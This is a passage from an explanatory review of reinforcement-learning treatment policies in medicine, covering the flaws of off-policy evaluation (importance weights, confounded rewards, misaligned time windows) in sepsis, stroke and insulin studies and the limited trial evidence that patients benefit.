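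Jeter and colleagues' explanation was that importance sampling leaves difficult cases out of the AI's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score. If the AI would have treated her differently, her weight is close to zero, so her death hardly affects the AI's score. They argued that a policy could "game the system" simply by departing from the doctors' choices in hard cases.

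Their own rebuilt version used sicker patients, 40% of whom died. Its best policy scored about 40, compared with roughly 15 to 20 for the doctors. Worryingly, this was also the version that left a patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug score was misleading, because it came only from the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI Clinician's score had the same fault. Their system recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did, whereas a policy that benefited from the bias would mostly recommend no treatment. They also noted that the doctors' policy was closer to the zero-drug policy than the AI's was, yet had the lowest score of the three. They added that no one can tell from the records who was right when the AI and the doctors disagreed.

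The reply rules out the simplest version of the objection, but a policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still get its score from unusual patients, because the score depends on those whose treatment matched the policy from start to finish. In a similar experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, those were 25 patients with short stays. Komorowski and two of his colleagues on the AI Clinician, Leo Celi and Aldo Faisal, were among Gottesman's co-authors.

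Jeter and colleagues also overstate their claim about gaming. The AI Clinician learned from its table of transition probabilities, and importance sampling was used only afterwards to score it, so the policy could not have learned to avoid hard cases to raise its score. Choosing the best of 500 candidates is a more plausible source of bias, because the highest score may belong to a version whose few matching patients happened to survive. Testing on a second set of hospitals reduces that risk but doesn't change which patients count towards the score. Knowing the effective sample size behind the 84.5 would do more to settle the argument than either side's reasoning about doses.

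### When random treatment wins

The 2024 paper "Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination", by Zhiyao Luo and colleagues, drew on more than 17,000 evaluation runs with sepsis records. The ranking of policies changed with the reward and the evaluation method, and in some set-ups a random policy beat the trained ones.

The weights can cause a wrong ranking of this kind. A policy that chooses at random among 25 treatments gives each one a probability of 4%. Suppose a patient received three treatments in a row that doctors choose only 1% of the time. Each ratio is 4, so her weight is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Another patient received three treatments that doctors choose half the time, so each ratio is 0.08 and her weight is about 0.0005. The first patient counts 125,000 times as much as the second. Most patients in these records survived, and if the first patient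 did too, the random policy scores close to the maximum.

The weights are also sensitive to errors in β, which researchers have to estimate. If the true probability of each of those rare treatments was 2% instead of 1%, the first patient's weight should have been 8 instead of 64. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, a doctoral thesis (Luo, 2025), examines errors in the model of doctors' choices and in the estimated values as sources of this instability. It recommends comparing every learned policy with simple rules and with models that imitate doctors, and checking results separately for different groups of patients. In a later experiment on insulin in intensive care, Luo used naive policies to help select the evaluation method and reported that the learned policies performed about as well as clinicians.

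This check is easy to run and useful. If a random policy wins, the evaluation can't support a claim for the learned policy, just as it can't show that random treatment is good for patients.

### Patients who did better when doctors agreed with the system

Some studies use a simpler argument. They compare patients whose doctors happened to follow the system's advice with patients whose doctors didn't, and report that the first group did better.

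VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, is a recent example. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and other centres published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. They developed it on 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. After weighting to adjust for differences between patients, those whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. These figures come from Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods.

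Nobody assigned these patients to treatment guided by VentPilot, and doctors may agree with the system more often when a patient is easy to manage. Suppose 100 easy patients have 20 ventilator-free days each and 100 difficult ones have 8 each, whatever their doctors do. If doctors agree with the system for 80 of the easy patients and 30 of the difficult ones, the comparison is as follows.

| | Easy patients | Difficult patients | Average ventilator-free days |
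|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors agreed with the system | 80 | 30 | 16.7 |
| Doctors disagreed | 20 | 70 | 10.7 |

Agreement with the system appears to give patients six extra days, although the system's advice made no difference to anyone. Weighting can remove this gap only if the records show which patients were difficult. Nonalgorithmic reports that the VentPilot team also ran a fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured the system, but the result is in units of reward and isn't the source of the extra days.

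Sepsis studies often show this kind of association as a U-shaped curve, with mortality plotted against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, the policy's doses seem to be right. In the AI Clinician study, for example, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

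Gottesman and colleagues plotted this curve for their learned policy and got the expected U shape. They also got a U shape for the random policy and for the policy of never treating anyone. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

For the no-treatment policy, the distance from the recommendation is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive larger doses. The learned policy's curve looks similar because of how researchers group the doses. A few patients receive very large doses, so on a scale wide enough to show them, most of the dose levels the policy can recommend are close to zero. Its curve therefore mostly shows that patients on high doses were more likely to die. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots and recommend asking clinicians whether the policy's advice makes sense.

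### A score from 2026

A recent study of steroids shows how hard a published score can be to interpret. Glucocorticoids reduce inflammation but can weaken the body's defence against infection, and sepsis trials have given conflicting results about their benefit. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to train a policy on data from MIMIC-IV. The policy chooses a dose once a day for up to seven days, and they scored it by fitted Q-evaluation.

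| Records | Patients | Learned policy (95% interval) | Doctors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3,070 | 1.94 (1.91 to 1.96) | 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) |
| eICU, a multi-hospital database | 372 | 1.82 (1.78 to 1.85) | 1.71 (1.67 to 1.74) |

The policy had the higher score in both databases and among patients with low, medium and high SOFA scores. But the policy scores don't fit the study's stated reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. Since 38.6% of the MIMIC-IV patients died, the doctors' average return on that scale is at most 0.23. A second version of the reward adds up to 0.15 a day for improvements in SOFA and blood sugar, but even if every patient earned the maximum for seven days, the average would be below 1.3. A score of 1.84 must therefore be either badly overestimated or on another scale that the article doesn't explain, and in both cases a reader can't convert the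 difference of 0.10 into lives saved.

The intervals also look too narrow for the evidence. With 372 patients, the actual survival outcomes alone would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 on the stated scale, but the reported margins are below ±0.04. They probably reflect how little the model's predictions vary, and they don't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues sorted MIMIC-IV patients by expected return and found that those with higher expected returns survived more often. This shows that expected return is related to prognosis, as any reasonable severity score is, but not that a different dose would have changed the outcome.

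The policy's main recommendation was to use steroids less. On the first day in the eICU records, it would have given them to 22% of patients, while doctors gave them to 47%. However, the study excluded patients with no record of receiving a glucocorticoid, so its evidence about withholding the drug comes from patients who received it at some other time. Zhang and colleagues describe the policy as a source of hypotheses and call for prospective trials.

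### What careful practice adds

Evaluation is more convincing when developers design the policy so that the records can test it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* for loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid through the kidneys. Their patients had come through the emergency department and needed oxygen. The system made one yes-or-no decision a day for up to eight days. They trained it on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019.

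Their procedure, PROP-RL, identifies patient states in which the choice seems to make little difference to the outcome, and defers to doctors there. In those states, the policy's probabilities equal the doctors', so each ratio is 1 and the patient's weight doesn't change. The final policy deferred in 36 of its 60 states, recommended the doctors' majority choice in 22, and recommended against it in two. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the test set. Without deferral, every candidate policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the set used for checking it.

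Lee and colleagues also repeated the training over ten random splits of the data and compared several ways of grouping patients into states. They then removed these precautions to see how bad the resulting policy could be. Estimated mortality under the doctors' treatment decisions was 6.22%, close to the actual rate.

| Data splits | Ways of defining states | Worst-case estimated mortality | Beat the doctors in repeated resampling |
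|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 7.46% | 20.2% of the time |
| One | Several | 6.24% | 44.9% |
| Several | One | 6.00% | 70.7% |
| Several | Several | 5.70% | 96.7% |

An unlucky choice of split and state definition can therefore produce a policy that appears worse than the doctors, even with deferral in place.

The full procedure was estimated to lower mortality modestly, from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, so it just includes zero. The study's abstract reports a larger estimated reduction, from 3.8% to 2.2%, but only for the 2,152 stays (effective sample size 550) that passed through one of the two states where the policy went against the majority. Both results correspond to about 35 fewer deaths, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from those stays.

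The recommendation that needs testing is the diuretic, which the policy always recommends in the two states but doctors gave only about 35% of the time. The patients were older than average and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which may explain why doctors often withheld the drug. If doctors gave it mainly to patients who seemed strong enough to tolerate it, those patients might have survived more often even without it, and a large effective sample size would not reveal this bias. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confounding and regard evaluation on old records only as a way to choose which policies are worth testing on new patients.

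## Which errors in the records produce bad policies that score well?

Developers usually test a policy on patients they held back from training. This test exposes a policy that has only picked up chance patterns among the training patients. It can't expose a flaw found in all the records, or one that developers introduced while preparing them, because the test patients' records have the same flaw. Researchers have traced several bad policies to such errors, mostly by looking at something other than the score.

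### Too little treatment for the sickest patients

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. This happened because most of these patients received aggressive treatment and many died anyway, while the records included almost no equally sick patients whom doctors had left untreated.

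Suppose 60% of very sick patients die on high doses, which gives high doses a value of −20 on the ±100 scale. If the program extrapolates from milder patients who did well without treatment, it may estimate the value of no treatment at 10 and recommend it, even if its true value for very sick patients is −90.

Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning reduce this risk, but a sensible data-cleaning step can increase it. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment, which probably removed some of the few patients who were very sick, received little treatment and died.

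Importance sampling is bad at exposing the mistake because it gives no weight to very sick patients who received full treatment and died. The effective sample size among the sickest patients would be close to zero, but calculating it across all patients can hide this when most of the matches are milder cases.

### Too much of the only treatment available

In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues gave the system only one decision to make, whether to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube for mechanical ventilation). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. The system had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When the team added fluids and vasopressors to the list of actions, the overuse disappeared.

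The team found this error by comparing how often the policy and the doctors chose intubation, and it could easily be missed from the score alone. Many intubated patients also receive vasopressors and fluids. If the list of actions omits those treatments, a patient who received all three counts as a match for a policy that chose only intubation, and any benefit from the other two raises the policy's score. Sepsis systems have a milder version of this problem, since their actions include fluids and vasopressors but not antibiotics.

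### Different groupings, different advice

The AI Clinician used k-means to group patients into states. K-means starts from randomly chosen centres, so a second run can produce different boundaries between the groups. A patient near a boundary then joins a different group, and her recommendation comes from a different set of past patients.

Gottesman and colleagues tested how much this matters by sorting the same data into 100 groups five times. The four later runs agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. When the team used 200 groups, agreement with the original run fell to 14%. Two policies choosing at random among 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time, so the runs agreed more often than chance, but not enough for a doctor to rely on any one of them.

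Low agreement doesn't prove that the advice was harmful. Several doses may be about equally good for a given patient, and the figures don't show how far apart the conflicting doses were. But several runs could score well while recommending different doses for most patients. Developers can check for this by repeating the whole procedure, which takes only computing time.

### Pairing a treatment with its own effects

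A more widespread error concerns timing. Shengpu Tang, a computer scientist at Emory University, and his colleagues found it in 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis, according to the university. They published the finding in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026.

The error arises when researchers cut a patient's record into windows. An invented example with hourly readings shows how.

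| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00 to 07:00 | 72 at every reading | None |
| 08:00 | 55 | None |
| 09:00 | 55 | Doctors start norepinephrine |
| 10:00 | 70 | Norepinephrine continues |
| 11:00 | 75 | Norepinephrine continues |

The doctors started norepinephrine because the patient's blood pressure was 55. With four-hour windows, the state for 08:00 to 12:00 contains the average pressure, 64, which nobody could have calculated before the window ended. Two of the four readings in that average already reflect the drug's effect. The flawed method pairs this state with the norepinephrine given in the same window, as though the doctors had seen a pressure of 64 and then started the drug.

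Averaging a patient's blood pressure over a period that includes time after treatment can lead to undertreatment. When norepinephrine works quickly, it raises the patient's average pressure, and her record is assigned to a healthier state. The treated patients who remain in the low-pressure state are mostly those for whom the drug failed, so the drug appears useless for the patients who need it most.

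Overtreatment can arise in a similar way. If extra fluid lowers a patient's oxygen level within the window, the program treats the low oxygen as part of her starting condition rather than a result of the fluid, so the fluid looks safer than it is.

Emory University reports that the flawed systems would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, a policy with the flaw did not change mortality, while correcting the flaw reduced it by 8–10%. The university doesn't specify whether that is a relative reduction or percentage points, and a simulated benefit is weak evidence that real patients would live longer. But the simulations suggest that a timing error alone can cancel any benefit a policy might have had.

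When the test records contain the same misalignment, it inflates the policy's score, and the developer has no reason to suspect a problem. Tang's team included its own earlier work among the affected papers. Tang began to doubt the usual data preparation after working on a sepsis paper published in 2020. Developers seem to have taken the method from predictive models, which don't have to choose a treatment partway through the window.

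Shifting the treatments back by one step fixes this by pairing each state with the treatment given in the next window. The state for 08:00 to 12:00 then goes with the treatment from 12:00 to 16:00, so the system uses only information that was available before the decision.

### When fixed windows reverse cause and effect

The shift removes future information, but it can also separate a treatment from the reason doctors gave it. In the example, each method pairs the start of norepinephrine with a different blood pressure.

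| Version of the record | Pressure paired with starting norepinephrine |
|---|---|
| What the doctors acted on | 55 |
| State from the same window | 64 |
| State from the previous window | 72 |

In the shifted version, the doctors seem to have started a vasopressor at a normal pressure of 72, and the average then fell to 64, so the drop that prompted the treatment looks like its result.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV. They looked for cases where a high or low glucose reading led to a change in the infusion rate. Cutting the records into fixed time windows made the rate change appear to come before the reading in over 70% of these cases, and wider windows reversed the order more often.

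The figure is high because clinicians respond quickly. They increased insulin a median of 14 minutes after a high reading. Two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same four-hour window about 94% of the time if the window's boundaries are unrelated to them. Averaging also hides dangerous readings, since glucose levels of 3 and 9 mmol/L average to a normal 6.

Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients in a type 1 diabetes simulator. They generated the training records with a program that stood in for a competent clinician, adjusting insulin at irregular intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. They trained policies on the original records and on versions cut into two-hour or four-hour windows, using the shifted pairing. They then tested each policy on virtual patients it hadn't trained on.

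Conservative Q-learning and a related method, implicit Q-learning, both beat the simulated clinician when trained on the original records. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original records, but on the windowed records it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the clinician's for policies that did no better than the clinician.

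Tang's team compared correctly and incorrectly aligned windows, while Frost and colleagues compared windows against the original timing, so their results don't conflict. Together they suggest that the one-step shift is necessary when researchers use windows but may not be enough. The size of the loss in the simulator may not apply to intensive care, because the simulated clinician made decisions at random intervals, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse.

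Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare. Forty-three resampled their data into regular intervals, and 45 evaluated their policies only on old records, where this kind of error is hard to see.

The team also tried cutting the record into ten-minute steps, so that an hour at one infusion rate became six separate decisions. This kept the predicted scores fairly accurate, but the policies were worse than those trained on the original timing. They relied on being able to correct the dose every ten minutes, and in the irregular simulator a dose could run for much longer.

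Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times of decisions. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had earlier objected to reshaping medical data to fit fixed intervals. In a *semi-Markov* model, the time between decisions can vary, and the target for learning becomes

r + γ^Δt × V(s′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision, r is the discounted reward collected during that time, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state the patient has reached. If γ is 0.99 per ten minutes and the next decision comes an hour later, the program multiplies that value by 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. Only one of the 50 studies explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

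Wide windows can also make different policies look the same in testing. Sun and Tang, who used the shifted pairing, tested each of their sepsis policies on records cut into steps of one, two, four and eight hours. On the four-hour records, the policies from their more stable set-up scored between 94.4 and 94.9 out of 100, and under fitted Q-evaluation they all scored 95.3. On the one-hour records, the scores ranged from 93.3 to 97.6.

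The near-tie is partly a result of the test. Four-hour records don't show how a patient changed within each window, so Sun and Tang had to assume that a one-hour policy would repeat its first choice for the full four hours. This assumption removes any advantage the policy might gain from reacting sooner.

Hourly records allow a fairer test but leave less evidence, because the policy and the doctors have more chances to disagree. The test set had about 2,750 stays, but the effective sample sizes were 26 to 50 with hourly records, compared with 144 to 163 with four-hour records. The top score of 97.6 came from the smallest effective sample, so some of the spread in scores is probably due to chance.

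### When the reward measures how ill patients were

An outcome reward depends on both a patient's treatment and how ill she was at the start. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined how this affected a policy for preventing further strokes. The study used a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals, and its main analysis covered 44,894 of them.

The policy chose among six drug strategies, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. These included two antiplatelet drugs, or an anticoagulant with a statin. Its reward depended mainly on disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A second version added a penalty if the patient's condition worsened markedly within the first 72 hours.

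Rhee then built a model that predicted each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, and used the difference from the prediction as the reward:

corrected reward = −(actual disability − predicted disability) ÷ 6

Under the corrected reward, a patient with a predicted score of 4 who ended at 3 gets +0.17, while one with a predicted score of 1 who ended at 2 gets −0.17. Under the uncorrected reward, the second patient scores higher, −0.33 against −0.50, because she was less ill to begin with.

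| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| With a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Disability corrected for severity | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Disability and early worsening both corrected | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
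| Disability at one year, corrected | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

After the correction, none of the gains was distinguishable from zero. They were tiny even before it. The largest in the table is about 0.08 of a point on the Rankin scale, where one point is worth 0.167. Rhee also checked directly and found that none of the treatments was associated with significantly fewer repeat strokes.

A common check for confounding, the *E-value*, did not detect the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The version with the early-worsening penalty had a very high E-value, 18.37, but the measure only covers factors missing from the records, and severity was recorded and built into the reward. Rhee's calculation also divides the gain by its standard error, so a very small gain can produce a large E-value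 if it is consistent across the test data.

It is not obvious why the correction should change the gain. The predicted disability depends only on what was known before treatment, so subtracting it changes the average return by the same amount for the learned policy and the doctors' policy. A perfect evaluation would find the same gap between them with or without the correction, just as potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of treatments unchanged. Rhee argues that such guarantees don't hold when the reward is confounded. A simpler explanation for the change is that fitted Q-evaluation had failed to separate the effects of severity from those of treatment, even with 421 patient features in the state.

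The two rewards also differed in more than the severity adjustment. The uncorrected three-month reward included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which the corrected version dropped, and each reward produced its own policy. With the early-worsening penalty in place, correcting only the disability score changed the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, and correcting the penalty as well raised it to +0.0025. Whatever the exact cause, an estimate that changes this much when the reward is rewritten can't support a claim of improvement.

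The correction might also have removed some real benefit, if the prediction included part of the treatment's effect. Rhee puts this loss at no more than 27%. Adding it back would raise the corrected estimate from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, still under 3% of one Rankin point. These hospitals followed treatment guidelines closely, so a policy had little room to improve on their doctors, and the result doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere.

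### Using a policy in a different setting

A policy learned from sound records can still give bad advice where patients or clinical practice differ. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, warns that sepsis policies may not work in other settings or after practice changes. It adds that these policies usually assume no unmeasured confounding, which is rarely true.

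Moving a policy from intensive care to an emergency department could cause this kind of failure. By the time a patient with low blood pressure reaches intensive care, she has often received a lot of fluid, and a vasopressor may be the sensible next step. A patient who has just arrived at the hospital may have the same blood pressure but have received no fluid. If the state leaves out earlier fluid, the policy can't distinguish the two patients and may recommend a vasopressor for someone who needs fluid first.

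A score from intensive-care records wouldn't reveal this, even if the records came from many hospitals. The AI Clinician's second database covered 128 other hospitals, which tested whether the policy depended on the habits of one Boston hospital, but all the patients were in intensive care. Records from a new setting would be a stronger test if developers didn't repeat the same mistakes when preparing them. If they cut the new records into the same misaligned windows, the new score will be inflated too.

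The choice of reward can create apparent differences between hospitals. In the stroke registry, the policy at first seemed to offer the most benefit at hospitals whose doctors agreed with it least, with a correlation of −0.50 across the 20 hospitals. This could have been taken to show where the policy was most needed. After Rhee corrected the reward for severity, the correlation was −0.03.

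## Have patients done better when such systems were used?

Patients have done better in a few trials, mostly of treatments where a wrong choice does little harm. The best result comes from chronic pain, where a program that learned while it treated people did at least as well as standard therapy and used less than half the therapists' time. In intensive care, the evidence for learned policies still comes mainly from old patient records.

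### Less therapist time for chronic pain

Cognitive behavioural therapy helps people with chronic pain change their habits, cope mentally and return to normal activities, but therapists are scarce and many patients don't finish the course. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022) tested whether reinforcement learning could give each patient only as much therapist time as they needed. The researchers randomised 278 patients with chronic back pain from the US veterans' health system.

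Therapists offered the comparison group ten weekly telephone sessions of 45 minutes each. Patients in the other group used a short automated call every day to report how they were doing. Once a week the system used these reports to recommend a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session or a recorded message from the therapist. In the trial's protocol, published under the same title, the researchers planned to measure progress by daily step counts, as a sign of how well patients were functioning. Because the system learned during the trial, they put 1.4 patients in its group for every one in the comparison group.

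The main outcome was a score from 0 to 24 on a disability questionnaire, where lower is better. This was a *noninferiority* trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. After three months, the average score was 0.72 points lower with the learned program than with the standard treatment, with a 95% interval from 2.06 points lower to 0.62 points higher. After six months, it was 1.24 points lower, with an interval from 2.48 points lower to no difference. The program met the noninferiority criterion both times.

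More patients in the program's group also had a worthwhile improvement in disability by six months (37% versus 19%), but average pain intensity did not differ significantly between the groups. Neuroscience News reports that 82% of the program's group completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of those offered standard therapy.

This is good evidence for the program as a whole but weaker evidence that the reinforcement learning helped, because no group received the same mixture of long sessions, short sessions and recorded messages in an order set by chance or by a simple rule. A 15-minute call is easier to fit around a job than a 45-minute one, and that alone might have kept people from dropping out. The patients were also mostly men, with an average age of 64.

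### Learned messages against random ones

A trial of StayWell, a text-message mental health program, included the comparison missing from the pain trial. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* describes three groups. A learned policy chose the timing and type of tips for one group, these were chosen at random for the second, and the third received only messages asking about their mood.

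Average depression and anxiety scores fell by about a quarter over the trial, with declines in every group. The learned policy did not produce better results overall. It seemed to help people with mild depression more than the alternatives did, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, so a new trial needs to confirm the finding. People who received only the mood messages replied to more of them than people in the other two groups did.

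The general improvement matters when interpreting other studies, because people often join a trial when their symptoms are bad and then get better for reasons unrelated to it. If StayWell had enrolled only people who received the learned messages, the whole fall in symptoms would have looked like an effect of the policy.

### Insulin in hospital

The best-known test of a reward-trained policy for insulin had no comparison group. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. One part of the system predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin. The other learns doses by trying them on those predictions, with a reward based on blood sugar. It also learns to stay within the range doctors use.

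They tried it on 16 patients for five days. Doctors reviewed each recommendation and adopted 90.2% of them.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood sugar (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time in the target range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

None of the 16 patients had a dangerously low blood sugar reading that needed treatment. The trial shows that doctors could use the system on a ward without obvious harm to them. It can't show that the patients did better than they would have with ordinary care, because they had come into hospital to get their blood sugar under control and most competent dosing would have lowered it.

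RL-DITR's fall in blood sugar is little evidence that rewarding recovery helped, because a second system from the same Shanghai hospital achieved at least as large a fall, apparently without any such reward. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose the system's model by how closely its doses matched those in the records, which suggests that it learned by imitation. In 23 patients treated for about a week, average blood sugar fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L.

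Wang and colleagues had also compared RL-DITR with doctors on past cases. Measured against an expert panel's doses, the system was off by an average of 1.18 units, junior doctors by 1.46 and senior doctors by 0.95. This is reassuring about safety, but it measures agreement with experts, so a system that simply copied experts would also do well.

A larger insulin trial had a comparison group, but it appears to have tested the imitating system. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to doses recommended by Chen and colleagues' system or chosen by senior specialists. Doctors accepted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. Over five days, patients in the system's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for the specialists' patients. The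 difference was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0, and the researchers had set −6 in advance as the limit for noninferiority.

The trial therefore shows that a computer can match specialists at this task for a few days, but not that training on recovery helped.

Trials of "AI" insulin dosing do not all test reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, warns that the term covers several quite different methods. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a 12-week trial of an app in 84 people with type 1 diabetes. The app's weekly advice lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, by 0.40 percentage points more than a standard dose calculator (interval 0.05 to 0.75). However,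 the researchers describe a Bayesian method for adjusting doses, not a policy trained on reward. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* still classes reinforcement learning as an emerging research tool for type 1 diabetes.

### Tablets taken and steps walked

Other trials measured what people did, which may or may not lead to better health.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, which randomised 60 people with type 2 diabetes to daily text messages chosen by reinforcement learning or to no messages for six months. Electronic pill bottles recorded when patients opened them, and the system used this record of adherence as its reward. It could vary five features of a message, such as whether it mentioned loved ones or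 told patients how many days they had taken their tablets that week. No doctor approved the messages before they were sent.

Average adherence was 74.3% with the messages and 67.7% without, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the effect at 13.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 27.1. This estimate calls for caution because the trial was small, the interval is wide, and the adjustment roughly doubled the effect. Patients whose diabetes was less severe at the start seemed to benefit most, but this finding was exploratory, and the article gives the benefit as 36.6 points in one place and 33.6 in another.

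Because the comparison group received no messages, the trial can't show how much of any benefit came from the system's learning rather than from the reminders themselves. The system's predictions of adherence improved during the trial, which suggests that it was learning something. But StayWell shows that a learned policy can do no better than random messages.

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages walking. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, 37 adults used the first version for 42 days, and up to five times a day the app chose at random whether to send a suggestion. This is called a *micro-randomised trial* because it randomises each decision instead of each person. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* explains that the aim was to measure how suggestions affected activity afterwards, so that a later version could choose better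 moments to send them.

That later version, HeartSteps II, uses a bandit. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes how it adjusts the next day's chances of a suggestion every night, based on each person's responses. If someone responds in the mornings but ignores suggestions at work, she will get more in the morning and fewer at work. If she stops responding, the program sends fewer suggestions for a while.

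Researchers have found out a good deal from HeartSteps about how to learn safely from people in daily life, but less about recovery. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* describes the participants in HeartSteps II as overweight but otherwise healthy, so they had no illness to recover from.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a much larger trial that randomised 13,463 Fitbit users to learned prompts, random prompts, prompts based on a fixed rule or no prompts. This design separates the effect of learning from the effect of receiving prompts at all. The fixed rule used each person's answers to an initial survey. It is an important comparison because a hospital or insurer could adopt such a rule without a learning system. The main outcome is the change in daily steps over two months, so the trial can establish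 whether people walked more but not whether they became healthier.

### Starting vasopressin earlier

OVISS is the best-developed case for a learned policy in intensive care, but the evidence for it is entirely retrospective. In a 2025 *JAMA* paper, Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the policy on the records of 3,608 patients with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine, then tested it on the records of another 10,845 such patients. Every hour, the policy chose whether to start vasopressin or wait. It did not control the dose or any other treatment.

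The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critique for intensive-care doctors, describes the reward, which gave 1 point for each hour a patient survived and subtracted 20 if she died. It also gave 3 points when her SOFA score fell and 1 point each when her lactate fell, her low blood pressure recovered to 65 mmHg or she needed less norepinephrine.

The learned policy would give vasopressin to far more sepsis patients than doctors did, and would start it earlier, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. The article reports that the records cover 232 American hospitals.

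| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated that the policy would earn a higher reward than a model trained to imitate the doctors. They also found that patients had lower odds of dying in hospital if their doctors had started vasopressin when the policy would have, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 and an interval from 0.73 to 0.91. For patients with a 30% risk of death, that would mean a risk of about 26% instead.

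Nobody assigned patients to follow the policy, so this comparison doesn't prove that earlier vasopressin saves lives, though CHEST Physician's headline presents it as proof. VentPilot's extra ventilator-free days have the same weakness. According to The Bottom Line, the comparison also covered only patients who received vasopressin. If so, it provides evidence about when to start the drug, but little evidence about the many patients whom the policy would have given it to and doctors didn't.

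The E-value for the result is 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor that made both early vasopressin and survival 46% more likely could explain away the whole association. A factor that made both about 27% more likely would be enough for the interval to include no effect. A doctor's impression at the bedside could plausibly matter that much. The Bottom Line points out that the records lacked heart scans and the time it takes colour to return to pressed skin, both of which doctors use when deciding on vasopressin.

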